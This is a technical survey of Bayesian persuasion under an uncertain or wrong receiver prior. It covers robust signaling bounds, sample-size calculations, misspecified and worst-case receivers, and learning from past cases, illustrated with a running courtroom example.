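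$$1-\rho(1-\delta) \;\le\; \frac{(1+p_0)\,\delta}{p_0} \;=\; \frac{2(1+p_0)\,\varepsilon}{p_0^2 D}.$$

Zu and colleagues round $1+p_0$ up to 2, which gives the constant 4 in their bound. With at least two states, $p_0$ can't exceed 1/2, so the same proof gives 3 instead.

The altered scheme convicts 54% of defendants, so the prosecutor loses 0.06 where 0.007 would have been enough. Part of the excess loss comes from altering the recommendation to acquit, which the judge would already have followed under every nearby prior. The recommendation to convict is also safer than necessary, since it would persuade even a judge who put the rate of guilt at 0.273. The construction is useful for proving that a safe scheme with a small loss exists, but a sender can find the best safe scheme by solving the linear program.

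### Starting from an estimate

A sender who has only an estimate $\hat\mu$ of the true prior $\mu^*$ must build the safe scheme around $\hat\mu$. Li and Lin prove a version for this case in *Information Design with Unknown Prior*. Suppose that $\hat\mu$ and $\mu^*$ are at most $\varepsilon$ apart, that both give every state probability at least $p_0$, and that $\varepsilon \le p_0^2D/2$. Any scheme that is persuasive for $\hat\mu$ can then be turned into one that is persuasive for every prior within $\varepsilon$ of $\hat\mu$, and this lowers the sender's payoff at $\hat\mu$ by at most $6\varepsilon/(p_0^2D)$. If the original scheme was optimal at $\hat\mu$, the new scheme's payoff at $\mu^*$ is within $14\varepsilon/(p_0^2D)$ of the best payoff available to a sender who knows $\mu^*$.

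The constant 14 comes from comparing two schemes, one optimal for the estimated prior and the other for the true prior. Li and Lin robustify both, and each change lowers the sender's expected utility by up to $6\varepsilon/(p_0^2D)$. Moving the comparison from one prior to the other and back adds another $2\varepsilon$, which is at most $2\varepsilon/(p_0^2D)$, so the total loss is at most $14\varepsilon/(p_0^2D)$.

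Li and Lin apply the same tilt, followed by a little full revelation, and then merge each revealing message into the recommendation it would lead to. The earlier method, from Zu and colleagues, works for any persuasive scheme with a loss of at most $4\varepsilon/(p_0^2D)$, although Li and Lin write that it works only for schemes that are optimal at the estimated prior. Zu and colleagues use optimality only at the end of their proof, to equate the original scheme's value with the optimum, and the bound holds without that step. Li and Lin's more important addition is the guarantee at the true prior.

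The letter $D$ means different things in the two papers, so Li and Lin's $D$ can't be used in the other paper's formula. Theirs is a payoff margin. With the receiver's payoffs between 0 and 1, for each action there is some belief at which the action beats every alternative by at least $D$ in expected payoff. In the courtroom this $D$ is 1, because a judge who is certain of guilt gains 1 by convicting, while the radius is 0.5. A payoff margin also depends on the units of payoff. If the judge's payoffs were a hundredth as large, she would reach the same verdicts and the radius would stay at 0.5, but the payoff margin would fall to 0.01 and Li and Lin's bound would become a hundred times weaker.

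For the courtroom with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, building around the true prior of 0.3, the schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Posterior after "convict" | Conviction rate | Loss | Loss allowed by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best safe scheme | 0.506 | 0.593 | 0.007 | |
| Construction of Zu and colleagues | 0.533 | 0.540 | 0.060 | 0.89 |
| Construction of Li and Lin | 0.533 | 0.562 | 0.038 | 0.67 |

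Li and Lin's construction does better here because it moves posteriors towards certainty. The posterior after "acquit" is already certain innocence, so the construction leaves it unchanged.

### An instance where safety is expensive

The courtroom example shows that the sender sometimes cannot avoid a loss proportional to $\varepsilon$. Zu and colleagues built another example to show how large the constant of proportionality can be. It has three states, $\omega_0$, $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$, and five actions. The sender gets 1 if the receiver takes $a_1$ or $a_2$ and 0 otherwise. The true prior gives $\omega_0$ probability $p_0$ and splits the rest equally between the other two states.

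The receiver's payoffs make the regions for $a_1$ and $a_2$ long, thin wedges. Let $b$ be the receiver's belief in $\omega_0$, and let $d$ be the belief in $\omega_1$ minus the belief in $\omega_2$. Working from the payoff table, $a_1$ is optimal when

$$|d-D| \;\le\; \frac{D\,(b-p_0)}{1-p_0-2D},$$

for $b$ up to $1-2D$. The region for $a_2$ is its mirror image, with $-D$ in place of $D$. At $b=p_0$ the wedge has no width at all, and it opens slowly as $b$ grows.

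With a known prior, the sender uses two equally likely messages whose posteriors are exactly at the tips of the two wedges. These posteriors average to the prior. The receiver always takes $a_1$ or $a_2$, and the sender gets 1.

Now suppose the receiver may overestimate $\omega_1$ by $\varepsilon/2$ and underestimate $\omega_2$ by the same amount, or the reverse. Either error moves $d$ by about $\varepsilon$, which takes the posterior out of the wedge. To keep the posteriors inside despite the error, the sender has to move them to a wider part of the wedge, where the belief in $\omega_0$ is higher. Because $\omega_0$ occurs only with probability $p_0$, the sender can then send the two useful messages less often.

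With $p_0 = 0.1$ and $D = 0.01$, an error of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ forces the belief in $\omega_0$ up from 0.10 to about 0.18. The sender can then send the useful messages at most $0.10/0.18$ of the time, and the payoff drops from 1 to about 0.56. Uncertainty of one part in a thousand costs 44% of the value. For small $D$, the loss is roughly

$$\frac{(1-p_0)\,\varepsilon}{Dp_0+\varepsilon},$$

which is proportional to $\varepsilon/(Dp_0)$ as long as $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $Dp_0$.

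Zu and colleagues state a lower bound of $\varepsilon/(8Dp_0)$ on the sender's loss for every $\varepsilon$ below $D$, but that range is too wide. Near $\varepsilon = D$ the bound is about $1/(8p_0)$, which is more than 1 if $p_0$ is below 1/8, and the sender can't lose more than 1. The last step of their proof works when $\varepsilon \le Dp_0$. Their printed formulas for the best safe scheme also don't give the known optimum at $\varepsilon = 0$, so the figures above come from the payoff table. Neither error affects the conclusion that the sender's loss can grow as fast as $\varepsilon/(Dp_0)$.

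### When an action has no room

As $D$ shrinks, the upper bound grows without limit, and at $D=0$ it is uninformative. An instance in the appendix shows that small errors can then cause as large a loss as larger ones. In this instance, the receiver can either guess which of three states has occurred, getting 1 for a correct guess, or take a safe action that always gives 1/3. The sender gets 1 if the receiver takes the safe action and 0 otherwise.

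Playing safe is optimal only if all three states are equally likely, because otherwise the best guess has a better than 1/3 chance of being right. The region for the safe action is therefore a single point. With a true prior of (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), the sender recommends playing safe whenever the first or third state occurs and a quarter of the time in the second. Each state then contributes 1/6 to the probability of that recommendation, so the posterior is uniform and the sender gets 1/2. If the receiver's prior can be even slightly off in any direction, no scheme can safely recommend this action, so the Gap is 1/2 for every positive $\varepsilon$.

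A small increase in the safe action's payoff lets the sender recommend it again. If the payoff were $1/3+\tau$, the action's region would contain a ball of radius $2\tau$, and the sender could recommend it safely against errors of up to about $\tau$. If $\tau$ were 0.01, the receiver's estimate would have to be within about 0.01 of the truth. With a less accurate receiver, the sender would again have no safe recommendation worth making.

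The condition on $p_0$ supports the one on $D$. If some state had probability zero, a receiver with the true prior could reach only beliefs that give that state no weight. An action's region might have no interior among those beliefs even if it contains a ball in the space of all beliefs.

### Rare states

The upper bound grows like $1/(p_0^2D)$ and the lower bound like $1/(p_0D)$. Zu and colleagues left the exact dependence on $p_0$ as an open question in their 2021 version. The 2024 journal version has the same two bounds with the same constants, and in it they describe the upper bound as almost tight except for a factor of $1/p_0$.

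Refining their construction removes most of that factor when there are few states. Neither version contains the derivation, but it uses only their steps. They use the same tilt for every message, large enough for the worst case, a message that magnifies errors by $1/p_0$. Only a message that points strongly to a very rare state magnifies errors this much, and the sender can't send such a message often.

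To use this fact, let $M_a$ be the largest ratio, over all states, of the posterior probability after message $a$ to the prior probability. Because posteriors average to the prior,

$$\sum_a w_a M_a \;\le\; \sum_{\omega}\sum_a \frac{w_a\,\mu_a(\omega)}{\mu(\omega)} \;=\; |\Omega|.$$

Now tilt each message by its own amount, $\delta_a = 4\varepsilon M_a/D$. When $\varepsilon \le p_0D/4$, this is enough to keep every posterior in its region for all priors within $\varepsilon$. The average tilt is at most $4|\Omega|\varepsilon/D$, and restoring the average of the posteriors costs one factor of $1/p_0$, as before. The result is

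$$\text{Gap}(\mu,B(\mu,\varepsilon)) \;\le\; \frac{6\,|\Omega|\,\varepsilon}{p_0D}.$$

For larger $\varepsilon$ the right-hand side exceeds 1, so the inequality holds trivially.

For a fixed number of states, this bound scales with $p_0$ and $D$ in the same way as the lower bound. With ten states, the rarest with probability 0.001, it reduces the multiplier of $\varepsilon/D$ from 4 million in the original bound to 60,000. With ten equally likely states, the original bound is better, with a multiplier of 400 instead of 600. How the loss depends on the number of states remains unclear, because the instance that gives the lower bound has only three.

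The remaining factor of $1/p_0$ reflects a real loss, and the wedge instance shows where it comes from. The sender may need a rare state to move posteriors away from a boundary, but that state has only limited probability mass. In games where the sender doesn't need a rare state for this purpose, the bound greatly overstates the loss.

### How many observations does the receiver need?

These bounds can be converted into a sample count for a receiver who learns the prior by counting past states. The count below is derived from the results above and isn't a theorem in either paper. It assumes that the sender knows the true prior and the sample size $n$ but hasn't seen the sample.

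The frequencies in $n$ independent draws differ from the true prior by at most $\sqrt{|\Omega|/n}$ in expected $\ell_1$ distance, as Zu and colleagues show in their appendix. One draw can change this distance by at most $2/n$, so McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result on functions of independent draws, limits how far the distance can exceed its average. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the receiver's error is no more than

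$$\varepsilon = \frac{\sqrt{|\Omega|}+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\beta)}}{\sqrt n}.$$

Let the sender use the best scheme that is safe for this $\varepsilon$. If the receiver's estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the sender loses at most $4\varepsilon/(p_0^2D)$. Otherwise the sender loses at most 1, and this happens with probability at most $\beta$. To keep the total expected loss below a target $\lambda$, allow $\lambda/2$ for each part. The receiver then needs at most

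$$n = \frac{64\left(\sqrt{|\Omega|}+\sqrt{2\ln(2/\lambda)}\right)^2}{p_0^4\,D^2\,\lambda^2}$$

observations. Halving the target loss takes about four times as many, and so does halving $D$. Halving $p_0$ takes sixteen times as many by this formula. With the refined bound it takes only four times as many, because $p_0^4$ becomes $p_0^2$ in exchange for an extra factor of order $|\Omega|^2$.

The formula is far too conservative to use for planning. For a loss of 0.05 in the courtroom example, it gives about 216 million case files, while the direct calculation in the previous section reached that loss with about 1,000. Most of the excess comes from the upper bound on the Gap, which is about 124 times too large here. The sample count grows with the square of the bound, so this inflates it by a factor of about 15,000. The rest comes from the cautious treatment of sampling error. A sender working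 on a particular game would do better to compute the Gap by linear programming and simulate the receiver's estimates.

The rate is more trustworthy than the constants. For a fixed game, the sender's loss falls like $\sqrt{(\log n)/n}$, as in the courtroom example, however many states and actions there are. In the wedge instance, the receiver's estimate typically errs by about $1/\sqrt n$ in exactly the harmful direction, so a rough calculation suggests the receiver needs on the order of $1/(p_0^2D^2\lambda^2)$ observations, even if the sender accepts some disobedience instead of guarding against every nearby prior.

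For a platform, $n$ is the number of past items whose quality the user has learned about, which may be far fewer than the platform has on record. If a user sees reviews of a random 1% of a million items, the user's estimate is as accurate as one from 10,000 draws, and the platform needs a neighbourhood ten times as wide as it would if the user had seen reviews of all million. This calculation assumes the 1% is random. If people mostly review items they loved, the user's estimate converges to the wrong distribution, and a neighbourhood that shrinks around the true prior will eventually exclude that estimate.

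## What if the receiver's beliefs stay wrong however much data arrive?

A larger sample reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct a biased selection of cases or faulty reasoning, such as ignoring dependence or underweighting evidence.

If more data won't correct the receiver's beliefs, the sender can't wait for the errors to disappear. How well the sender can do then depends on how much he or she knows about those errors.

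### A wrong belief that the sender knows

Alonso and Câmara assume that the two parties know each other's priors. Write $\mu_S$ and $\mu_R$ for the priors of the sender and the receiver, and $\nu_S$ and $\nu_R$ for their posteriors after the same message. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\nu_R(\omega) = \frac{\nu_S(\omega)\,r(\omega)}{\sum_{\omega'}\nu_S(\omega')\,r(\omega')}, \qquad r(\omega) = \frac{\mu_R(\omega)}{\mu_S(\omega)}.$$

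The scheme has dropped out of the formula. Whatever investigation the prosecutor runs, he can work out the judge's posterior from his own and the ratio of their priors. He can therefore plan entirely in terms of his own posteriors, which must average to his own prior. He chooses a distribution $\rho$ of posteriors to solve

$$\max_{\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho}\bigl[v(\nu_S,\nu_R)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\rho}[\nu_S] = \mu_S,$$

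where $v(\nu_S,\nu_R)$ is the payoff he expects, given his own belief, when the judge acts on hers. This is the standard persuasion problem with a different payoff function. Disagreement gives the sender no new ways to move beliefs, but it changes what each movement is worth.

Suppose the judge believes 40% of defendants are guilty, while the prosecutor knows the true rate is 30%. The ratio $r$ is 4/3 for guilt and 6/7 for innocence, so the judge's posterior reaches 0.5 when the correct posterior is only about 0.39. The prosecutor can report two thirds of innocent defendants as guilty, which raises the conviction rate from 60% to 77%. The judge is then right only 53% of the time, but would be right 70% of the time by acquitting everyone.

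Disagreement can also make persuasion worthwhile when it would be useless under a shared prior. Suppose the judge's sentence is ten years times her probability of guilt, and the prosecutor wants long sentences. If they share a prior of 0.3, the average sentence is three years under every scheme. If the judge's prior is 0.2 and the prosecutor's is still 0.3, the sentence is two years when he reveals nothing and averages three under full disclosure. If the judge's prior is 0.4, the sentence is four years when he reveals nothing, and any informative scheme lowers the average.

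This prosecutor should leave an overconfident judge alone when there are two states, but that advice can fail when there are three. In an example from Alonso and Câmara, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects. The politician gives the three values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, while the bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. Without a pilot test, effort is 1.7. The politician expects full disclosure to lower average effort to 1.1. But a test that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5 lowers effort to 1.5 if it is and raises effort to 1.83 if it isn't. The politician expects average effort of 1.8 with this test, because he thinks the chance that the benefit isn't 1.5 is 90%, compared with the bureaucrat's 60%.

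When the receiver's action equals the expected state and the sender's payoff varies smoothly with that action, a sender facing three or more states can gain in this way for almost every pair of priors. The gain is real only if the sender's prior is correct, and Alonso and Câmara take no position on whether it is. If the bureaucrat's prior is correct, the test leaves average effort at 1.7.

A wrong prior can also help the receiver. In the main example of Senkov and Kerman, a consultant advises a company on whether to continue a project. The consultant wants it to continue exactly when it is sustainable, and the company wants it to continue exactly when it is profitable. The company knows how common each feature is but treats them as independent:

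| Project | True probability | Company's belief | Chance of "continue" if the company knows the true prior | Chance of "continue" if it assumes independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsustainable, loss-making | 0.50 | 0.455 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsustainable, profitable | 0.15 | 0.195 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Sustainable, loss-making | 0.20 | 0.245 | 1 | 1 |
| Sustainable, profitable | 0.15 | 0.105 | 1 | 1 |

The company underestimates how often a sustainable project is also profitable, so it finds the consultant's original recommendation unconvincing. To persuade it, the consultant has to recommend more projects that are profitable but unsustainable. The company then makes the right decision for profit 76% of the time instead of 70%, and the consultant gets the decision she wants 89% of the time instead of 95%.

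Senkov and Kerman prove that the receiver gains from this error exactly when it makes the states in which the two parties agree seem less likely than they are. The error can also make those states seem more likely. Suppose the overall frequencies of sustainable and profitable projects stay the same, but only 5% of projects are both. The company now thinks such projects are twice as common as they are. The consultant's best scheme is to recommend continuing all of them, along with 43% of the sustainable projects that lose money. The company believes that a recommended project has a 50% chance of profit, but the true chance is 28%. Its decisions are right 62% of the time, and it would do better to ignore the consultant and terminate everything.

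### An error of known form but unknown size

A sender who deals with the same receiver repeatedly may be able to measure an error the receiver never corrects. Pan and colleagues study this for a receiver who acts on $\alpha\nu + (1-\alpha)\mu$, a mixture of the correct posterior $\nu$ and the prior $\mu$. The sender knows $\mu$ but not $\alpha$, and learns about $\alpha$ from the receiver's actions over $T$ rounds.

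In the courtroom example, a judge with parameter $\alpha$ convicts when the correct posterior is at least $0.3 + 0.2/\alpha$. The prosecutor could find this threshold by binary search, halving the range of possible values of $\alpha$ each time he sees how she responds to an informative report. His regret would then grow like $\log T$. But he loses only a few convictions if his evidence is slightly too strong, and all of them if it is slightly too weak.

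Pan and colleagues therefore approach the threshold from the safe side. The prosecutor starts with evidence strong enough for the most stubborn judge who can be persuaded, and weakens it step by step until she acquits. He then returns to the last step that worked and repeats this with the step size squared, so the steps shrink from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on. Each pass contains at most one failure. If the range left to search has length $\varepsilon$, a pass takes at most about $1/\varepsilon$ steps of size $\varepsilon^2$, and each successful step adds at most about $\varepsilon$ to the regret, so the total regret from a pass stays bounded. Six passes are enough for a million cases. Regret grows like $\log\log T$, in the courtroom and in games with any finite number of states and actions, and Pan and colleagues prove that no method can achieve slower growth in general.

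This guarantee assumes that the sender knows the prior. Pan and colleagues treat the case where the sender knows neither the prior nor the bias as an extension, outside the main theorem. That case is difficult because different errors can produce the same behaviour. A judge with the correct prior and $\alpha = 0.7$ convicts when a report is at least 3.3 times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one. A judge who updates perfectly but believes that 23% of defendants are guilty uses the same threshold.

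With only two verdicts, the prosecutor doesn't need to tell these judges apart, because he uses only the ratio of 3.3. But suppose the judge could also impose a heavier penalty, which required a belief of 0.9. Proof of guilt would bring the second judge to certainty but the first only to 0.79, so the prosecutor would need to know which judge he faced. The search method works because one unknown number moves all the decision boundaries in a predictable way. An unknown prior adds more dimensions, so the sender no longer has a single safe side from which to approach the boundaries.

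### When the sender knows only a set of possible beliefs

A prosecutor who has to collect evidence before the court assigns a judge can't learn that judge's beliefs from earlier verdicts. Kosterina (2022), in *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, assumes that such a sender knows only that the receiver's prior gives each state at least a certain probability. With finitely many states, the set of possible priors is

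$$C = \{\mu_R : \mu_R(\omega) \ge (1-a)\,g(\omega) \text{ for every } \omega\},$$

where $g$ is a reference prior and $a$, between 0 and 1, measures the sender's ignorance. For example, both parties might have seen a share $1-a$ of a large body of past cases, with the receiver alone having seen the rest. Collecting more cases would not shrink $C$ if that share stayed the same.

The receiver either approves or refuses, and the sender always wants approval. The sender's objective is

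$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\mu_R\in C}\;\sum_{\omega}\mu_S(\omega)\Pr(\text{approval}\mid\omega;\pi,\mu_R).$$

The minimum is over the receiver's belief alone, and the sender still uses $\mu_S$ to judge how often each state occurs.

With two states, the worst belief is simply the lowest one. If $g$ puts the rate of guilt at 0.3 and $a$ is 0.1, the prosecutor designs his scheme for a judge with a prior of 0.27 and convicts 56% of defendants. With more states, the worst belief depends on the scheme. Kosterina lets the state be a number $w$, such as the quality of a project, and has the receiver approve if its expected value is at least $w^*$. The best scheme recommends approval with probability

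$$\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } w \ge w^*,\\[2pt] \min\{c/(w^*-w),\,1\} & \text{if } w < w^* \text{ and } I(w)\ge t,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad I(w)=\frac{f_S(w)}{g(w)\,(w^*-w)},$$

where $f_S$ is the density of the sender's prior, $g$ is now also a density, and $c$ and $t$ are constants that depend on the game. The index $I(w)$ selects the bad states that are worth including. They are states that the sender thinks likely, that the receiver need not give much weight, and that lie close to the threshold.

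Under a known common prior, the sender would always recommend approval above some cutoff and never below it. The curve $c/(w^*-w)$ spreads the recommendation over more states because the receiver loses $w^*-w$ from a wrongful approval. Multiplying this loss by the probability of approval gives $c$ in every state on the curve, so shifting a receiver's pessimism from one of these states to another doesn't make the receiver harder to persuade.

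One of Kosterina's examples has states 0, 1 and 2 and a threshold of 1.6. The receiver can be one of two types. Both think state 2 has probability 1/2, but one type gives the other half to state 0 and the other type gives it to state 1. To persuade both types with one message, the sender recommends approval every time in state 2, two thirds of the time in state 1 and a quarter of the time in state 0.

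The same example shows that one message per action is not always enough when beliefs are unknown. Suppose the sender thinks states 0 and 1 are equally likely and state 2 is impossible. The scheme just described leads to approval with probability 11/24. The sender can do better by sending one message in state 0 and another in state 1, and each of them half the time in state 2. A receiver who rules out state 0 approves after the first message, and one who rules out state 1 approves after the second, so the sender expects either type to approve with probability 1/2. But a receiver whose prior is the average of the two would refuse after either message. If the set of possible beliefs includes such averages, the advantage disappears, and Kosterina proves that two messages are enough for the set $C$.

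Making the sender more ignorant can help or hurt the receiver. As $a$ grows, the sender recommends approval in more bad states, but less often in each. Kosterina shows that either effect can dominate, so greater ignorance can hurt both parties. Still, the receiver always prefers an ignorant sender to one who knows the receiver's prior exactly. In the courtroom, that preference is a reason to delay telling prosecutors which judge will hear a case.

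Rosenthal derives the set of possible priors from observed behaviour. The prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants can't narrow the prior further than 20% to 70%, even if the figure comes from a million cases. In this model the judge's prior is correct, so the unknown prior determines both how often each state occurs and how the judge responds. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\mu\in\mathcal{P}}\;V(\pi\mid\mu),$$

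where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of priors that could have produced the observed actions and $V(\pi\mid\mu)$ is the sender's payoff when the receiver responds optimally under $\mu$.

Rosenthal looks for a *saddle point*, a scheme and a prior such that the scheme is the sender's best for that prior and the prior is the worst for a sender using that scheme. If the game has one, the sender can guarantee as much as if that prior were known to be true. With two states and any number of actions, a saddle point exists as long as the sender's payoff rises with the receiver's action. Raising the prior probability of the favourable state makes the favourable message more frequent and never makes the receiver's response to either message worse for the sender, so the lowest prior is the worst.

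With two actions and more than two states, no saddle point exists, because the worst candidates can't be ranked. The sender can't guarantee even the result already visible in the data. A prosecutor who has watched the court convict 40% of defendants has no scheme that guarantees a 40% conviction rate. More records of verdicts wouldn't help, but it would be enough to learn the frequency of each state in which the receiver strictly prefers the action the sender dislikes, such as the frequency of each type of innocent defendant.

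### Private information instead of a wrong prior

A judge's belief may also surprise the prosecutor because she knows something he doesn't. Hu and Weng (2021), in *Robust persuasion of a privately informed receiver*, start from a correct prior $\mu$ that both parties share. The receiver then sees a private signal, and the sender knows only that the resulting belief lies in some convex set $K$. The sender's objective is

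$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\tau}\;\mathbb{E}_{\nu\sim\tau}\bigl[W_\pi(\nu)\bigr],$$

where $W_\pi(\nu)$ is the expected payoff from scheme $\pi$ when the receiver's private belief is $\nu$, and $\tau$ ranges over the distributions of private beliefs within $K$ that average to $\mu$.

That last condition matters most when the sender knows nothing about the receiver. If the judge could hold any prior, she might be certain that every defendant is innocent, and the prosecutor couldn't guarantee any convictions. But if 30% of defendants are guilty, correct private information can't make her certain of innocence in every case. Hu and Weng show that full disclosure is optimal in this case, which guarantees the prosecutor a conviction rate of 30%.

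If the prosecutor can narrow down the judge's private belief to an interval, he can do better. Hu and Weng find that the best scheme in the courtroom takes one of two forms. When the prior is below a certain cutoff within the interval, the prosecutor uses the ordinary scheme for the lowest belief in the interval. When the prior is above the cutoff, he gives up on persuading judges with low beliefs so that he can win more convictions from the others.

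Suppose the judge's private belief could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.5. The ordinary scheme for a belief of 0.02 guarantees a conviction rate of 31%. The prosecutor can instead use reports of many different strengths, chosen so that the conviction rate is zero for beliefs below 0.06 and rises linearly above that. The conviction rate is then convex in her belief, so private information can't lower its average, and this scheme guarantees 34%. If all private beliefs are known to lie close to the prior, the guarantee is close to the known-prior optimum in almost all games.

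Dworczak and Pavan (2022), in *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best*, give the sender a best guess as well as a fear. The guess, which they call a conjecture, might be that the judge will hear no other evidence. The fear is that an adversary, Nature, will reveal more after seeing the sender's message. Let $\hat V(\nu)$ be the sender's payoff at posterior $\nu$ if the conjecture is right, and $\underline{V}(\nu)$ the lowest expected payoff that Nature can bring about from there. The sender solves

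$$\max_{\rho\in\mathcal{W}}\;\mathbb{E}_\rho[\hat V], \qquad \mathcal{W}=\arg\max_{\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_\rho[\underline{V}],$$

where $\rho$ ranges over distributions of posteriors that average to the prior. The guarantee comes first, and the conjecture only decides among schemes with the best guarantee.

In their main example, half of defendants are innocent, a quarter have committed a misdemeanour and a quarter a felony. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 2/3. Suppose her sentences range from two years, when she is certain the crime was a misdemeanour, to ten years, when a felony is at least as likely as a misdemeanour. If the prosecutor were sure that she would hear no other evidence, he would report all the guilty and half of the innocent as "guilty", for an average sentence of 7.5 years across all defendants. But the probability of guilt among those reported would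 then be exactly 2/3. If a hostile witness occasionally exposed a felon, the probability in the remaining cases would fall below 2/3, and she would acquit nearly everyone.

Full disclosure guarantees an average of three years, and no scheme can guarantee more, because the witness could always reveal everything. Dworczak and Pavan's solution identifies the innocent but does not reveal which crime the others committed. At worst, a witness then reveals the crime, so the guarantee is still three years, and the average is five if no witness appears.

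Their general result allows a scheme to leave a set of states mixed together if, at every belief over those states, the sender's payoff with unfavourable tie-breaking is at least as high as under full disclosure. The scheme must separate all other combinations. In the original two-state courtroom, guilt and innocence fail this test, so full disclosure is the only solution.

### Is planning for the worst case too cautious?

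A prosecutor who discloses everything to guard against a hostile witness gives up half his convictions, and the witness may never appear. Dworczak and Pavan reply that a sender should be cautious only where caution protects him. In the three-state example, full disclosure is never better than leaving the two crimes mixed together and is sometimes worse, so a sensible worst-case planner wouldn't choose it. They prove that at least one of their solutions always avoids this defect, meaning that no other scheme does at least as well against every response by Nature and better against some.

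They also show that the sender need not be certain of the worst case. Suppose the sender maximises a weighted average of the worst-case payoff and the conjectured one. Under a mild condition on payoffs, any weight on the worst case above some threshold below 1 leads to the same schemes as putting the guarantee first. In the two-state courtroom, the threshold is one half, because with a weight of $\lambda$ on the hostile witness, the 3/7 scheme is worth $0.6(1-\lambda)$ to the prosecutor and full disclosure is worth 0.3. So the reply doesn't justify full disclosure for a prosecutor who thinks a hostile witness is possible but unlikely.

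The sender can also limit which leaks to worry about. Kitano and Yanagita (2026), in *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion*, attach to each scheme $\pi$ a set $L(\pi)$ of more informative schemes that might take its place. The sender values a menu of actions $A$ together with a scheme at

$$U(A,\pi)=\inf_{\pi'\in L(\pi)}\;\sum_{m}\;\min_{a\in c_m(A)}\;\sum_{\omega}\mu(\omega)\,\pi'(m\mid\omega)\,v(a,\omega),$$

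where $c_m(A)$ contains the receiver's best actions after message $m$. If $L(\pi)$ contains only $\pi$, this is the standard model with unfavourable tie-breaking, and larger sets represent greater pessimism.

Kitano and Yanagita identify conditions on a sender's choices under which the sender behaves as if maximising this formula, but they don't derive an optimal scheme. The new condition is that the sender's fears about leaks don't depend on the menu. They also assume that nothing leaks if the sender reveals nothing. This fits cases where the receiver seeks a second opinion on a message, but not cases where a witness would appear anyway.

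These replies concern extra information, and Dworczak and Pavan note that their techniques don't apply to Kosterina's problem of an unknown prior. In the courtroom example, the case for caution is stronger when the prior is unknown. Suppose the prosecutor thinks the judge's prior is probably the correct 0.3 but might be stuck at 0.25. The 3/7 scheme convicts 60% of defendants if the judge's prior is 0.3 and none if it is 0.25. Reporting only a third of the innocent as guilty convicts 53% in either case. This cautious scheme is better on average when the chance that the judge's prior is 0.25 exceeds one in nine.

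## What if the receiver must learn from past cases what the messages mean?

All the judges so far knew how the investigation worked. Many receivers don't know the scheme, let alone the prior. A shopper who reads "highly recommended" on a website can't look up how often the shop says this about bad products, and can only go by how earlier recommendations turned out. Sood and Best study a receiver in this position.

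The sender in the model knows the prior, both parties' payoffs and the number $K$ of past cases that the receiver will see. He privately commits to a scheme before those cases are drawn. The receiver then sees the state and the message in each of the $K$ cases, which are drawn independently from the prior and the scheme. After that, a new state occurs, the scheme produces a message, and the receiver acts.

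A *learning rule* $\ell$ turns the sample and the new message into a belief about the state. The main example is counting:

$$\ell(\omega \mid m) = \frac{\text{number of past cases with state } \omega \text{ and message } m}{\text{number of past cases with message } m}.$$

The receiver takes the best action under this belief and breaks ties the way she thinks the sender would like. She doesn't use the prior or the scheme, or consider what scheme a sender with these payoffs would want. Most of the results hold for any *consistent* rule, meaning one whose belief converges to the correct posterior as the sample grows.

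The receiver can't learn what a message means by counting past cases if the message isn't in the sample. Sood and Best assume that she then does what would be best under the true prior, so the judge acquits. This assumption is slightly awkward because the receiver doesn't know the prior, although she might have picked up the right habit without knowing the reason for it. They mention other possibilities, such as a receiver who follows any unfamiliar recommendation. With such a judge, the prosecutor could convict nearly everyone by wording each report differently.

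### The prosecutor's trade-off

Suppose again that 30% of defendants are guilty, and that the investigation returns G for all of them and for a share $x$ of the innocent. Let $X$ be the number of guilty defendants with a G in the judge's sample, and $Y$ the number of innocent ones. She convicts on a G if $X \ge Y$ and she has seen at least one G before. The prosecutor's conviction rate is

$$V_K(x) = (0.3 + 0.7x)\,c_K(x), \qquad c_K(x) = \Pr(X \ge Y,\; X \ge 1).$$

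The first factor is how often he sends a G, and the second is the chance that the judge's sample leads her to believe it. Raising $x$ increases the first, but it also puts more innocent defendants labeled G into her sample.

At the known-prior optimum of $x = 3/7$, a G is equally likely to come from a guilty or an innocent defendant. The judge's sample is then as likely to lean toward guilt as toward innocence, and $c_K$ tends to 1/2 as $K$ grows. The prosecutor sends a G in 60% of cases but on average convicts only about 30% of defendants, even when the sample is very large. His result is the same if the judge knows the scheme and learns only the prior.

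The October 2025 draft of the paper has a heading for simulations but no results under it yet. The formula is easy to evaluate for the courtroom, though, and the prosecutor's best choice comes out as follows:

| Past cases | Share of innocent reported as guilty | Chance the judge believes a G | Conviction rate | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 51% | 0.51 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.39 | 63% | 0.36 | 72% |
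| 10 | 0.26 | 78% | 0.38 | 79% |
| 20 | 0.24 | 86% | 0.40 | 81% |
| 100 | 0.28 | 94% | 0.47 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 98% | 0.54 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 99.6% | 0.58 | 72% |

The conviction rates for the larger samples are close to those for a judge who knows the scheme and has the same number of files on guilt (0.48, 0.55 and 0.58). Near $x = 3/7$, the judge's estimate has 1.4 times the variance if she doesn't know the scheme, so she needs about 40% more cases to be equally reliable. In this example, at least, the prosecutor loses little when the judge has to learn what a G means as well as how common guilt is.

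### Why the best payoff converges although the best scheme's payoff doesn't

In the table, the prosecutor's best conviction rate rises towards 0.6 and his best $x$ towards 3/7. Sood and Best prove that, in general, as $K$ grows, the sender's best payoff converges to the known-prior optimum and the best scheme converges to the scheme that achieves it. But a sender who used that limiting scheme could do far worse at every sample size.

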